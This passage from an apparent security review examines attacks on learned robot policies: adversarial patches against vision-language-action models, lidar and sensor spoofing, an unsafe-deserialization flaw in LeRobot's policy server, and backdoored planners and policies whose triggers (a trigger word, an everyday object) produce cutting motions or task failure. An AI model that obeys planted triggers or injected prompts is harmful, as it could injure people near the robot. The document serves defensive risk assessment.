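$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The weights add up to 1, so one region can gain weight only if others lose it. For example, if the cup and gripper contribute 60 to the denominator and the rest of the scene contributes 40, the cup and gripper have 60% of the weight. Adding a patch that contributes 300 cuts their share to 15%, even though nothing is covering the cup. The policy then has much less information about where to close the gripper.

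*VLAGuard* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) supports this explanation. A patch designed only to draw attention caused more failures than one designed to disturb the match between the image and the instruction. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious, using shifts in attention as a convenient measure of disruption but not as proof of what caused the robot to fail.

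A robot also compounds its own errors. Liu and colleagues describe how a wrong movement changes what the camera sees, and how the unfamiliar view then leads to another wrong movement. Software that labels photographs makes each mistake separately, but a robot arm that starts towards the wrong place may never return to the right path.

### A patterned ball and printed patches

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, put a patterned ball, six centimetres across, in view of a two-armed robot. They tested two VLAs, Pi0 and RDT, on 13 tasks in simulation and five on a real robot. Averaging the study's results for each task gives these success rates:

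| Setting | Policy | Without the ball | With the ball | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, tidy desk | RDT | 59.5% | 27.2% | 32.3 |
| Simulation, tidy desk | Pi0 | 76.7% | 36.8% | 39.9 |
| Simulation, clutter and changing light | RDT | 33.2% | 2.0% | 31.2 |
| Simulation, clutter and changing light | Pi0 | 35.7% | 1.8% | 33.8 |
| Real robot | RDT | 43.2% | 17.6% | 25.6 |
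| Real robot | Pi0 | 60.2% | 28.4% | 31.8 |

The study's headline range of 31.2 to 39.9 percentage points therefore comes entirely from simulation. Its "transfer rate" of 81% to 82% is the share of the drop in success seen in simulation that remained on the real robot, although the study once describes it as a fall in success.

Failure meant a missed task, such as not picking up a bottle. Yang and colleagues did not count collisions or measure force, but they did measure how far the simulated gripper strayed from its normal path. The average deviation was 19% to 27% of the distance between the path's start and end, or roughly 10 to 14 centimetres for a 50-centimetre movement. An error of that size could bring the arm into contact with someone's hand, but the experiment does not show how often it would.

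The attackers did not need the policy's weights, but they did need a great many of its outputs. Designing the pattern took about a week on a data-centre processor. Someone with a copy of the policy could do this privately, but a visitor watching a robot at work could not collect nearly enough outputs.

Yang and colleagues did not test a plain ball, so some of the drop may have come from having any unfamiliar object on the desk. Yin and Zhang's simulations include the missing comparison, though with flat patches and an attacker who had full access to the model:

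| Policy | Failure rate, no patch | Random patch | Designed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.2% | 49.5% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version | 3.2% | 19.7% | 97.7% |
| Pi0 | 14.5% | 19.2% | 62.6% |

A random pattern produced about a third of the extra failures for OpenVLA but only a tenth for Pi0. This suggests that most of the ball's effect on Pi0 came from the ball's particular pattern. But a ball can also block the arm or hide the target, so the comparison is only rough.

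In a June 2026 study, Wang, Han and colleagues tested how well a patch works when the attacker sees only the start of a task. The attacker had the camera images, actions and gripper positions from the first 10 to 40 frames. The attacker could also query the policy and use some of its internal values, but could not alter the policy or command the robot. OpenVLA failed 81% of simulated runs on average when the patch was made from 30 frames, and 59% when it was made from 10. These figures include any runs that would have failed without a patch.

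The researchers then printed an 18-centimetre patch and stood it facing the camera above a real robot arm. In 50 trials per condition, the arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle in a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between bowls. This is the strongest physical result of the three studies, but the attack required knowledge of the model's internals, and Wang, Han and colleagues say their method does not cover policies whose internals are completely hidden. Making each patch took about 50 seconds on a data-centre processor, so an attacker would probably have to target a task that the robot repeats.

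These failures were also missed tasks. In simulation, however, the policy's direction of movement mostly changed by 30 to 60 degrees in the first frame after the patch appeared. A sudden turn like this matters more when a person is beside the robot.

A patch can work on tasks it was not designed for. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) designed patches on one group of tasks and tested them in simulation on four groups. One attack cut OpenVLA's success rate to between 0% and 7%, and Pi0's to between 8% and 40%.

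Simple image filters were a poor defence. Wang, Han and colleagues found that blurring or compressing the images lowered the 81% failure rate by less than two percentage points. Yin and Zhang had more success by retraining the part of OpenVLA that processes images. Its failure rate with a patch fell from 100% to 25.9%, close to the rate with no patch, even when they redesigned the patch to attack the retrained model. On a real arm, the same method raised average success under attack from 23.0% to 67.4%. The defence in the November study instead compares what the policy sees with the robot's own joint readings, which a printed pattern cannot change.

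### From a fooled detector to a whole car

Cars provide better evidence of whether such attacks work against a finished product, because researchers have been altering traffic signs for years. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that its signs consistently fooled one commercial car's perception system in real driving. But most studies tested only the detector, the model that finds signs in single images.

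Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested how a detector's mistakes affect the car's driving. They filmed altered stop signs on a real road from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each of four detectors found the sign at each distance. They then used those rates in a simulated car that also tracked objects, planned and braked. The most effective attack fooled its detector 71.2% of the time, but none of the five attacks made the car run a stop sign in ten runs at each of three speeds between 25 and 35 miles an hour.

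The attacks worked mainly at long range, but the car only had to detect the sign before it needed to brake, about 15 metres away at 30 miles an hour. One detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, which gave the tracking software plenty of detections to use.

The 71.2% figure also overstates the attack's effect. That detector found no signs beyond 20 metres, altered or not. It missed the unaltered sign 66% of the time, averaged over the study's nine distance ranges, so the attack added only about five percentage points to the miss rate.

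Attackers can fool a whole vehicle, though this is harder than fooling a detector alone. When Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned the attacks to account for braking distance and the rest of the car, the rate of stop-sign violations in simulation rose by around 70 percentage points.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the 2025 NDSS security conference, tested attacks on four commercial cars. The researchers, who knew nothing about the cars' software, designed stickers to fool publicly available detectors and put them on stop signs and 25-mile-an-hour signs. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign to its driver. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 failed in all three attempts. The other two succeeded every time, both against the same car's recognition of stop signs, and the researchers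 reported them to the manufacturer.

The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original studies had reported an average of 51.6% when they moved an attack from one detector to another. The published rates also poorly predicted which attacks would work. The method with the highest published rate, 89.8%, fooled none of the cars, while one with a published rate of 18.9% hid the stop sign from one car every time.

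Memory may be part of the reason. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds and then hid it for up to a minute. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign when they drove past the place where it had been. If a car has $n$ chances to detect a sign, an attacker who wants to hide it must succeed at every one, while an attacker who wants the car to see a fake sign needs to succeed only once. With success probabilities $h_i$ and $a_i$ at each independent chance,

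$$P(\text{hidden})=\prod_{i=1}^{n}h_i,\qquad P(\text{fake sign accepted})=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-a_i).$$

If an attack has a 50% chance of fooling each of five detection attempts, it hides a sign 3% of the time, because it must fool all five, and fakes one 97% of the time, because it needs to fool only one. The commercial tests covered only hiding, so their low success rate is weak evidence about fake signs.

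Memory cannot fully explain the result, because the car without lasting memory resisted every attack, and the car that failed did remember signs. The low test speed may also have helped the cars. A 50-metre approach takes about 22 seconds at 5 miles an hour but less than five at 25, so the stickers had to hide the sign for much longer than they would on a road.

The experiments on robot arms measured whether the robot completed its task, so they come closer to testing the whole system than experiments that measure only detection rates. They still leave out much of what a product would contain. None tested whether a separate safety controller would have stopped a dangerous movement. A product might also store the last detected position of a person, which would make that person harder to hide but could also make a false obstacle last longer.

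### When the sensor itself is wrong

A sensor converts light, sound or motion into an electrical signal and then into numbers. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2019) points out that nobody can authenticate the first step. A digital signature can prove that a reading came from the robot's own lidar, but not that the light reflected off a real obstacle.

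Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities*, divide these vulnerabilities into two kinds. In the first, the signal is of the type the sensor is meant to measure but is too strong or outside the intended frequency range, such as a light bright enough to saturate a camera. In the second, the signal is of a different type, such as a laser that can make a microphone register speech in a silent room. Most of the attacks they review need no physical access to the target, but many assume that the attacker has first studied an identical device, which is easy if the robot is on sale.

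Lidar is one of the most extensively tested sensors. According to IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Vulnerable to Attack, Study Finds*, a team from the University of California and Keio University in Japan spoofed nine popular lidar systems. The team could insert fake objects and hide real ones. A fake object could make a robot stop needlessly, and a hidden one could cause a collision.

Sound can disturb the tiny vibrating parts inside motion sensors. Xiao and colleagues explain that a sound near a part's natural frequency makes it resonate, so the sensor reports motion that has not happened. A stabilised camera uses such a sensor to cancel shake, so false readings can make it blur a steady picture. The vision software then receives a bad image although nobody has touched the lens or the scene. A walking robot also uses motion sensors to balance, so the same weakness could affect its balance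 as well as its vision.

Satellite navigation has the clearest record of interference outside the laboratory. In April 2024, the airline Finnair suspended flights to Tartu in Estonia for a month after interference forced two aircraft to turn back. Flights resumed once the airport had a landing procedure that did not depend on satellites. In May 2025, the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea, and maritime analysts suspected interference with its satellite positioning. Jamming blocks the signal, so the receiver usually reports a fault, whereas spoofing can make it report a believable but wrong position. Either could affect a delivery robot or lawnmower that navigates by satellite, but not most indoor robots.

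Gong and colleagues count sensor spoofing among the threats that robots built on foundation models inherit from older machines. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes work by Mu and colleagues in which spoofing a VLA's visual sensors caused severe failures in perception and movement. An attacker could also use a laser or ultrasound to send a robot's microphone a spoken prompt injection that people in the room cannot hear.

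A successful demonstration does not show how often an attack would work in practice. *A Systematic Study of Physical Sensor Attack Hardness* (Kim, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2024) measures an attack's difficulty by how often real use of a robotic vehicle meets the attack's preconditions, which include the vehicle's settings and the strength and duration of the false signal. Suppose an attack works 95% of the time when conditions are right, but only 2% of journeys meet them. It would then succeed on 1.9% of journeys chosen at random. An attack tree that used the 95% figure would overstate the risk fiftyfold, unless the attacker could wait for the right conditions or create them.

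Comparing different sensors can expose a false reading. eeNews Europe's *attack strategy fools lidar sensors on driverless cars* reports that researchers recommend pairs of cameras that estimate distance independently of the lidar. Spencer Hallyburton, who led the study, says nobody has sufficiently validated software for deciding whether the cameras and lidar agree, or what the car should do if they don't. Xiao and colleagues conclude that combining sensors helps but cannot completely prevent these attacks.

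The choice of sensor matters most for the safety controller. A printed patch that misleads a VLA has no effect on a controller that only measures distance with its own lidar. A false lidar signal could hide a person from both the policy and the controller if they share that sensor. In the invented attack tree from earlier, a misleading scene had a 2% chance of producing a harmful command, which the safety controller then had to miss. If the same false signal also blinds the controller, but the controller otherwise works normally, the probability of harm becomes

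$$0.02+0.98\times\bigl(1-0.9\times0.7\bigr)\times0.1\approx0.056.$$

That is almost 50% higher than the original 0.038, although the attack is no more likely to work. Giving the controller a separate sensor of a different type would remove most of the increase without changing the learned policy.

### When the attacker controls the camera feed

Many simulated patch attacks assume more access than a printed patch would need. Wang, Han and colleagues added the patch to the camera image after the simulator had produced it. Doing this on a real robot would require access to the software or the connection between the camera and the policy. A digital patch also stays clear and in the same part of the frame, while a printed one changes with the light and can be hidden by the arm. Such a simulation is therefore better evidence about an attacker who has broken into the robot's software than about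 a visitor with a printout. The trials with printed patches and the patterned ball are the relevant evidence about the visitor.

As with Dorzhiev's false range readings, an intruder who can replace camera images on a robot running ROS 2 without its security features can usually command the motors as well. How much the image attack adds depends on what else the attacker can reach:

| Attacker's access | What a misleading image adds |
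|---|---|
| The room, but none of the software | Possibly the only way to influence the motors |
| The camera feed only | Influence over motors that the attacker cannot command directly |
| The camera feed and the motor commands | Little, except a way to make sabotage look like a perception error |

The middle case can arise when a robot takes video from a separate camera on the wall, or when it sends images to a policy running in the cloud. Good security can also create it. If each program on the robot has permission to send only its own kind of message, an intruder in the camera software can't command the motors directly, but can still influence them by sending false images. A maker that restricts motor commands should therefore also protect the camera feed. Authenticating the images in transit would not be enough, because an intruder in the camera software could still send false ones.

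## Tampered models and the servers that run them

Printed patches and false sensor signals leave the policy unchanged, but an attacker can also alter the policy before it reaches the robot, or take over the computer that runs it. A critical flaw that allows such a takeover has already been found in a popular robotics toolkit, while the evidence on altered policies comes entirely from experiments.

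### The route from training data to motors

Many developers start from a base model that someone else has trained on a large collection of robot recordings. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of their own recordings. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, makes LeRobot, an open-source toolkit that supports the whole process. Its *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026) describes base models ready for fine-tuning, an option to train on rented computers, and a program that runs the finished policy on a robot.

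The policy often runs on a different computer from the robot's own. One policy in that release needs a graphics processor with 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory, more than a small robot is likely to carry. Trossen Robotics' manual *Async Inference* recommends a separate policy server for slow VLAs. The robot sends its observations to the server and receives a batch of future actions. Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* (2025) explains that separating prediction from movement keeps the robot from idling while it waits for the next batch.

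Different people can interfere at each step:

| Step | Who could alter it | Possible result | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone who contributes or labels recordings | A backdoor in the base model | Model |
| Base model | Its publisher, or an intruder in the publisher's account | A backdoor for everyone who downloads it | Model |
| Fine-tuning | A contractor, a data supplier or a cloud training service | A backdoor in one customer's robots | Model |
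| Model file | Whoever hosts or forwards it | Changed weights or, in some formats, code that runs when the file opens | Model or software |
| Toolkit and add-ons | Whoever maintains a package | Malicious code on the server or robot | Software |
| Policy server | An intruder, or another customer sharing its processor | False actions or corrupted weights | Software or hardware |
| Link to the robot | Someone on the network | Altered observations or actions | Software |

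Gong and colleagues class poisoned training data under the foundation model and a malicious version of a ROS 2 security package under the supporting ecosystem.

A digital signature on the model file would reveal changes made after publication, but not a backdoor that the publisher planted or one that entered through poisoned data without the publisher's knowledge.

LeRobot can record a robot at work, including when a person takes over to correct it, and use the recordings for the next round of fine-tuning. An intruder who alters those recordings could influence the robot's next policy without modifying the current one.

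### The LeRobot flaw

In April 2026, the security company VulnCheck disclosed a flaw in the link between LeRobot's policy server and the robot. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), versions up to 0.5.1 accept data over unencrypted, unauthenticated connections and unpack it unsafely, so anyone who can reach the server over the network can run code on it. The program on the robot's side has the same weakness.

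The data arrives in pickle, a format that the Python programming language uses to store and send objects. A pickle message can include instructions for rebuilding an object, which the receiving computer carries out as it unpacks the message. A message that should contain a camera image can therefore contain a program. Model files in this format carry the same risk. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* warns that a malicious pickle file disguised as a model can give an attacker full control of the computer that opens it.

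This is a classic software flaw, catalogued as "deserialization of untrusted data", a category that isn't specific to robots or AI. As in the takeovers of robot dogs and humanoids, the attacker doesn't have to mislead the policy, because the malicious code runs while the server is unpacking the message, before the policy receives any input.

An intruder who controls the server can choose the actions it sends, which may be enough to move the robot. The flaw on the robot's side could also let the intruder take over the robot's computer by sending a malicious reply.

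The Hacker News (2026) reports that Valentin Lobstein, who published the details, confirmed the flaw on version 0.4.3. The article mentions no test in which a robot moved. VulnCheck's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10. That score is based on damage to the computer running LeRobot and assumes no effect on other systems, so it is a poor guide to the risk of injury. LeRobot had almost 24,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, which shows its popularity but not how many policy servers an attacker could reach.

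Another researcher had reported the same flaw in December 2025. The LeRobot team acknowledged it in January, saying that this part of the code was experimental and needed an almost complete rewrite. Steven Palma, the project's technical lead, said that security in deployment had not been a strong focus because people mainly used LeRobot for research and prototypes. An earlier entry, GCVE's *CVE-2025-10772* (2025), recorded missing authentication in another part of the toolkit, which an attacker on the local network could exploit.

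It is unclear whether the fix has been released. VulnCheck's advisory says that Hugging Face planned to include it in version 0.6.0, which came out on 7 July 2026. The release announcement does not mention the flaw, and OSV's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), last modified on 16 July, lists versions 0.3.2 to 0.5.1 as affected but no fixed version. The announcement recommends version 0.5.1, which is vulnerable, for anyone who still needs an older Nvidia policy, GR00T N1.5. Until a release is confirmed to contain the fix, owners should keep the policy server on a network that only the robot and trusted computers can reach.

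Lobstein also found comments in LeRobot's code that silenced an automated warning about the unsafe unpacking. Hugging Face had created a safer file format, Safetensors, because of the dangers of pickle. Safetensors prevents a model file from running code when it opens, but it cannot show whether someone has planted a backdoor in the weights.

### A backdoor in a language planner

Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in language planners in *MuTRAP*, which they presented at the robotics conference IROS in October 2026. In their setup, a general language model runs on a central server, and each robot has a small set of extra parameters tuned for its job. The attacker supplies the tuning data or has access to the tuning process, but cannot alter the central model or the robot's hardware. Once the robot is in use, the planner must also receive an instruction containing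 a trigger.

The researchers tested seven language models with two triggers each. When a trigger was present, the tampered planners produced the harmful steps 97.3% to 100% of the time. Without one, they were at least 99.4% accurate on ordinary instructions. Both results are for written plans, not robot movements.

The team then ran ordinary plans from five of the models in a household simulator. Average success over six tasks was about 2 to 7 percentage points higher with the tampered planners than with the clean ones. Results for individual tasks varied much more. One model's success at petting a cat fell from 73.8% to 36.9%, while another's at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. Since the changes went in both directions, they may reflect differences between training runs. A tester who saw such a change would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

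The physical test used a UR5e robot arm on a wheeled Segway base. When its instruction contained the trigger, the robot made a cutting motion on a model hand instead of a plastic apple. The MuTRAP project page has videos of one malicious run and one normal run on the real robot. They show that a robot can carry out a malicious plan, but not how often it would succeed.

Patel (2026), in *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn*, points out that the researchers had compromised the model beforehand, so the trigger would not make an ordinary robot dangerous. Readers could easily miss this if they saw only a headline such as DeGeurin's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (2026). Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, considers the scenario practical because many robotics companies don't train their own language models and may use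 one trained by a third party.

One result could help defenders. In planners with 10 triggers, unrelated words also set off the harmful behaviour in up to 2.5% of cases. If each random word had an independent 2.5% chance of doing so, a tester who tried 100 words would find the backdoor with probability

$$1-0.975^{100}\approx0.92.$$

This estimate is optimistic because a backdoor with fewer triggers might misfire less often. It also depends on the tester, or a plan checker such as the same group's PROTEA, recognising the plan as harmful.

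### A backdoor that survives fine-tuning

Testing a VLA is harder because it may never produce a readable plan. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses an attack called INFUSE to test whether fine-tuning on clean data erases a backdoor in a downloaded model. The attacker has full control of the base model before its release, but no access to the user's data, the fine-tuning or the finished robot. The trigger is an everyday object in the camera's view.

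The researchers fine-tuned the tampered models on clean data and then measured how often they completed their tasks. Averaging the results for each task gives these success rates:

| Policy and setting | Clean model | Tampered, no trigger | Tampered, with trigger | Reported attack score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 96.4% | 95.0% | 3.1% | 95.3% |
| Pi0.5, simulation | 96.8% | 90.7% | 8.2% | 85.9% |
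| SpatialVLA, simulation | 42.7% | 40.8% | 0.7% | 91.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, real arm | 29.3% | 28.3% | 5.3% | 79.8% |

The attack score is easy to misread. Let $S_t$ and $S_n$ be the tampered model's success rates with and without the trigger, and $C_t$ and $C_n$ the clean model's rates in the same scenes. The score, capped at 100%, is

$$\left(1-\frac{S_t}{C_t}\right)\frac{S_n}{C_n}.$$

On the real arm, a Franka Research 3, the tampered model knocked over the right object in 44% of attempts without the trigger and 8% with it. The clean model's rates were 46% and 45%, so the score is $(1-8/45)\times(44/46)\approx79\%$. The score measures lost task success, not how often the arm did what an attacker wanted. Zhou and colleagues do not report how often the arm hit anything or came near a person.

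The clean model failed about 71% of its attempts on the real arm, so an owner who saw the tampered arm fail would probably blame the policy's ordinary unreliability. As policies improve, this kind of sabotage should become easier to notice.

Fine-tuning did weaken an older attack, BadVLA, which afterwards scored only 31.7% on OpenVLA in simulation. Fine-tuning therefore gives some protection against cruder backdoors, but not against those designed to survive it. Compressing the camera images, adding noise to them, or resetting up to a fifth of the model's modules also did little against INFUSE, which still scored at least 87%.

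Liu and colleagues conclude that good performance on ordinary tasks cannot show that a model is trustworthy, because a well-made backdoor preserves that performance. Even extensive testing can miss the trigger. If the trigger object appears by chance in one test scene in 1,000, the probability that it appears in none of 500 scenes is $0.999^{500}\approx0.61$. Liu and colleagues recommend tracing where the data came from, checking that the weights have not been altered, comparing different versions of the model, and searching for triggers.

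The attacker in this experiment needs a privileged position that most bystanders and network intruders will never have. But one tampered base model could affect the robots of every company that builds on it.

### Weights that change in memory

An attacker may also be able to corrupt a clean model after a server has loaded it. Rowhammer is a hardware fault in which rapid, repeated access to one row of a memory chip disturbs neighbouring rows and flips stored bits. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar of the University of Toronto caused such flips in the memory of an Nvidia A6000 graphics processor. In the worst case, a single flipped bit reduced an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%.

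One bit can matter this much because of how computers store weights. A common 16-bit format represents most numbers as

$$w=\pm(1+f)\times2^{\,e-15},$$

where $f$ is a fraction and $e$ is a whole number stored in five bits. Changing the highest of those five bits from 0 to 1 adds 16 to $e$, which multiplies the weight by 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and can overwhelm the rest of the calculation.

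In GPUHammer, the attacker had to run a program on the same graphics processor as the model, as another customer of a shared cloud server might. The experiment used image classifiers and no robot. A robot run by a VLA with similar damage would probably fail at almost every task, so its owner would notice quickly, but the robot's first few movements could still hurt someone. Steering the robot towards a chosen action would be much harder than making it fail, and GPUHammer did not test this.

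Checking the model file would not detect this attack, because the file on disk stays intact. Reloading the model would restore the correct weights until the next flip. Nvidia advised customers to turn on error-correcting memory, which can repair single flipped bits. Turning it on slowed models on the A6000 by up to 10% and used about 6% of the memory.

### Whether this has happened to a deployed robot

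No publicly documented incident shows a tampered policy in a robot in ordinary use. The MuTRAP and INFUSE experiments attacked models that the researchers had compromised themselves. For the LeRobot flaw, Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026) recorded only a proof of concept on 24 April, the day after publication. Radical Notion's undated page *Hugging Face LeRobot Vulnerabilities* finds no LeRobot entry in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

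The lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because an owner could mistake an attack for a malfunction, as staff at the smaller Polish heat plant did. To identify a backdoor, an investigator would need the exact weights the robot was using, its camera images from the time, and ideally a clean copy of the model for comparison. If someone kept the policy server's logs, a break-in through the LeRobot flaw should be easier to detect, because they could show an unfamiliar program or connection.

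## Which layer carries most of the risk

For robots already on sale, public evidence suggests that the software layer carries most of the risk. Attackers have repeatedly used it to interfere with real machinery, and researchers keep finding ways to break into it that take little skill. There is less evidence about the model layer, partly because few of the machines attacked so far had a learned policy. The risk of each layer also depends on the attacker, since a stranger in the room and a thief with a cloud password can reach different parts of the same robot.

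### The cases side by side

TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Verge into the company's cloud-connected talking robots. Sammy Azdoufal, who had found the DJI Romo flaw, could access 13 million conversations across what appeared to be the whole active fleet.

iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* describes a demonstration in Taiwan by the robot security company VicOne, using a robot dog run by a vision-language-action (VLA) model. VicOne's researchers had trained the dog to take up a fighting stance when it saw a picture of a boxer and to make a heart gesture when it saw a picture of a smiling woman. When they put a printed flyer in front of the woman's picture, the dog threw a punch. The attack needed only the flyer, but one demonstration on stage does not establish a success rate.

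The table lists both the layer an attacker entered and the layer where the harm arose, meaning the part that issued the harmful command, produced the false reading or exposed the data. For demonstrations, it gives the layer where harm would arise. It also gives a rough judgement of the skill, equipment and preparation required.

| Case | Starting access | Layer entered | Layer where harm arose | Evidence | Cost | Scale |
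|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Probably a contractor's laptop or drive | Software | Software | Incident | Very high | One plant |
| Triton | Remote access to the plant | Software | Hardware (safety controllers) | Incident | High | One plant |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Valid logins | Software | Software | Incident | Moderate | About 225,000 customers |
| Smaller Polish heat plant | A wind farm's gateway | Software | Software | Incident | Moderate to high | One plant |
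| Ecovacs vacuums | Probably leaked passwords | Software | Software | Incident | Low | Several homes; total unknown |
| *MSC Antonia* | Probably a radio transmitter | Hardware | Hardware | Suspected incident | Unclear | One ship aground |
| UniPwn | Bluetooth range | Software | Software | Demonstration | Low | Four robot models |
| Shark vacuums | One vacuum in hand | Hardware | Software | Demonstration | Moderate | Up to a whole cloud region |
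| Energize Lab robots | Remote | Software | Software | Demonstration | Unclear | About 68,000 robots |
| LeRobot policy server | Network access to the server | Software | Software | Proof of concept | Low | Number of exposed servers unknown |
| Lidar spoofing | A laser aimed at the sensor | Hardware | Hardware | Demonstration | Moderate | One robot at a time |
| Jailbreak of the Go2 | The owner's app | Model | Model | Demonstration | Moderate | One robot |
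| Signs that vehicles obey | A sign in view | Model | Model | Demonstration | Moderate to design, low to use | Vehicles that pass the sign |
| VicOne's flyer | A flyer in view | Model | Model | Demonstration | Low | One robot |
| AI agent on the G1 | Speech or text | Model | Software | Demonstration | Low to use | One robot, with a route to others online |
| Patterned ball and patches | An object in view, plus prior study of the policy | Model | Model | Demonstration | High | Usually one task |
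| Backdoored policy or planner | Control of training | Model | Model | Demonstration | High | Possibly every robot built on the model |

Five of the six incidents began in the software layer. The exception is the ship, where interference with satellite positioning is suspected but not confirmed. All six attacks that began in the model layer are demonstrations.

This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. The industrial plants had no learned policy to attack, and the Ecovacs intruders used the vacuums' ordinary remote control. The incidents show that people attack machinery through its software, but not whether the same people would choose the software or the learned policy on a robot that had both.

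The number of attacks per layer depends on whether they are counted by the table's entry column or its harm column. By entry, there are eight software attacks, six model attacks and three hardware attacks. By harm, the figures are nine, five and three, because Triton, the Shark attack and the attack on the G1's agent each ended in a different layer from the one where it began. These totals have no statistical meaning, since the table is a selection of well-documented cases.

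The layers differ more clearly in how many robots an attack can affect. A flaw in a cloud service can expose tens of thousands of robots at once, and a tampered base model could reach as many. A sign designed to mislead robots affects only those that pass it.

### What a count of flaws can show

The Robotic Hacking Community's database, launched on 2 December 2026, covers publicly disclosed weaknesses in robots, drones and related AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports these results from the group's first analysis, which used data up to 16 November:

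| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack possible over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 assessed | 79.1% |
| Attack requires touching the hardware | 8 of 1,134 assessed | 0.7% |
| Robot flaw open over a network, with no login or user action | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot flaw with confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot flaw judged capable of serious physical effects | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

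The first two rows do not account for 229 of the records. These probably belong to the "local" category of the standard severity scale, which covers attacks that need a program already running on the machine or a user who opens a malicious file. A tampered model file that runs code when opened would usually fall in this category, so the 79.1% figure may leave out part of the danger from downloaded models.

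The robot figures can be combined to give a minimum. If 167 flaws need no login and 128 have no confirmed fix, then at least

$$167+128-255=40$$

have both problems. The same calculation gives no minimum for the flaws that matter most to someone standing near a robot. Since 167 and 81 add up to only 248, the published totals do not prove that even one physically dangerous flaw is open over a network without a login. Several Unitree flaws suggest that the real overlap is substantial, but the totals alone cannot show how large it is. The group also stresses that the physical effects are its own assessment and not proven attacks.

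Counting flaws gives every record the same weight. The Shark flaw may have exposed hundreds of thousands of vacuums, while another record might describe a laboratory robot with a few dozen owners. The count also does not show whether anyone has used a flaw or whether a safety controller would have prevented injury.

Counting rules can also inflate the total. In *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, a forum discussion of an earlier database, one commenter objected that a single defect could have up to a hundred entries because many software packages used the same function. Other flaws, such as the 38 that Alias Robotics' AI agent found, never appear.

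Databases of software flaws are especially likely to omit model weaknesses. A typical entry names a product, the affected versions and ideally a fixed version. This format suits a missing login requirement much better than a planner's tendency to obey instructions on signs, which may vary with the wording and have no definite fix. Such a database will therefore make the software layer appear to carry most of the risk even if attacks on models are common.

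VicOne helped build the database, and researchers from its Lab R7 organise the community's Robotic Hacking Village, according to CTFtime, a site that lists hacking competitions. The company sells robot security, so it benefits if robots appear insecure. It has less reason to favour one layer, since it also staged the flyer attack and offers developers a free tool for simulating attacks on their own robots (VicOne, 2026).

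Counting exposed robots comes closer to measuring risk than counting flaws does. *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (DeMarinis et al., 2018) describes an internet scan that found two of the researchers' own machines, a Baxter robot and a drone, which they had not meant to put on the public internet. With the owner's consent, they also took over one of the robots they had found, to confirm that an outsider could read its sensors and control its motors. The scan is now eight years old. A new one would be more useful than another count of flaws, but it still would not show how many robots attackers had used.

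### Three views of where the danger lies

Huang and colleagues found ten flaws in the Go2 and conclude that the dominant risks come from the system around the model. Their best argument is that an intruder who logs in to the robot's computer can replace the control software or disable safety functions, however well trained the model is. Securing the computer protects the robot from that intruder even if the model behaves badly. This argument would hold even if they had found fewer flaws.

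The count of ten is weaker evidence, because it partly depends on where the researchers looked. They tested the rest of the system with many methods but the language model with only one. Huang and colleagues argue that the weaknesses reflect problems shared across the industry. Similar flaws in the much more specialised Vision 60 give this some support, but two makers are a small sample.

Research on jailbreaks and VLAs instead supports the view that the model creates vulnerabilities that ordinary patches cannot fix. A patched Bluetooth service can reject malformed messages without losing useful functions, but a robot that needs signs and speech to do its job cannot reject them all. Ma and colleagues add that attacks through a robot's surroundings bypass digital defences and can keep working across different models and software updates. On this view, someone could still attack a robot with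 no known software flaws by putting a sheet of paper in front of it.

The argument is strong on what remains after patching but weaker on how much harm a typical attack would do, since many of the experiments measured missed tasks or wrong decisions, not injuries. "No patch" is too strong if it means that no change helps, because retraining one VLA's vision component removed most of the effect of a printed adversarial patch. But retraining usually only makes an attack less likely to work, while a software patch can remove a specific flaw completely.

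A third view, from Ma and colleagues, is that an important class of failures arises from mismatches between layers. They give four reasons. A plan can make sense in words and still be physically unsafe: an order to grasp a fragile glass quickly may require more acceleration than the grip can hold. The same action can also have different results in different situations. In their notation,

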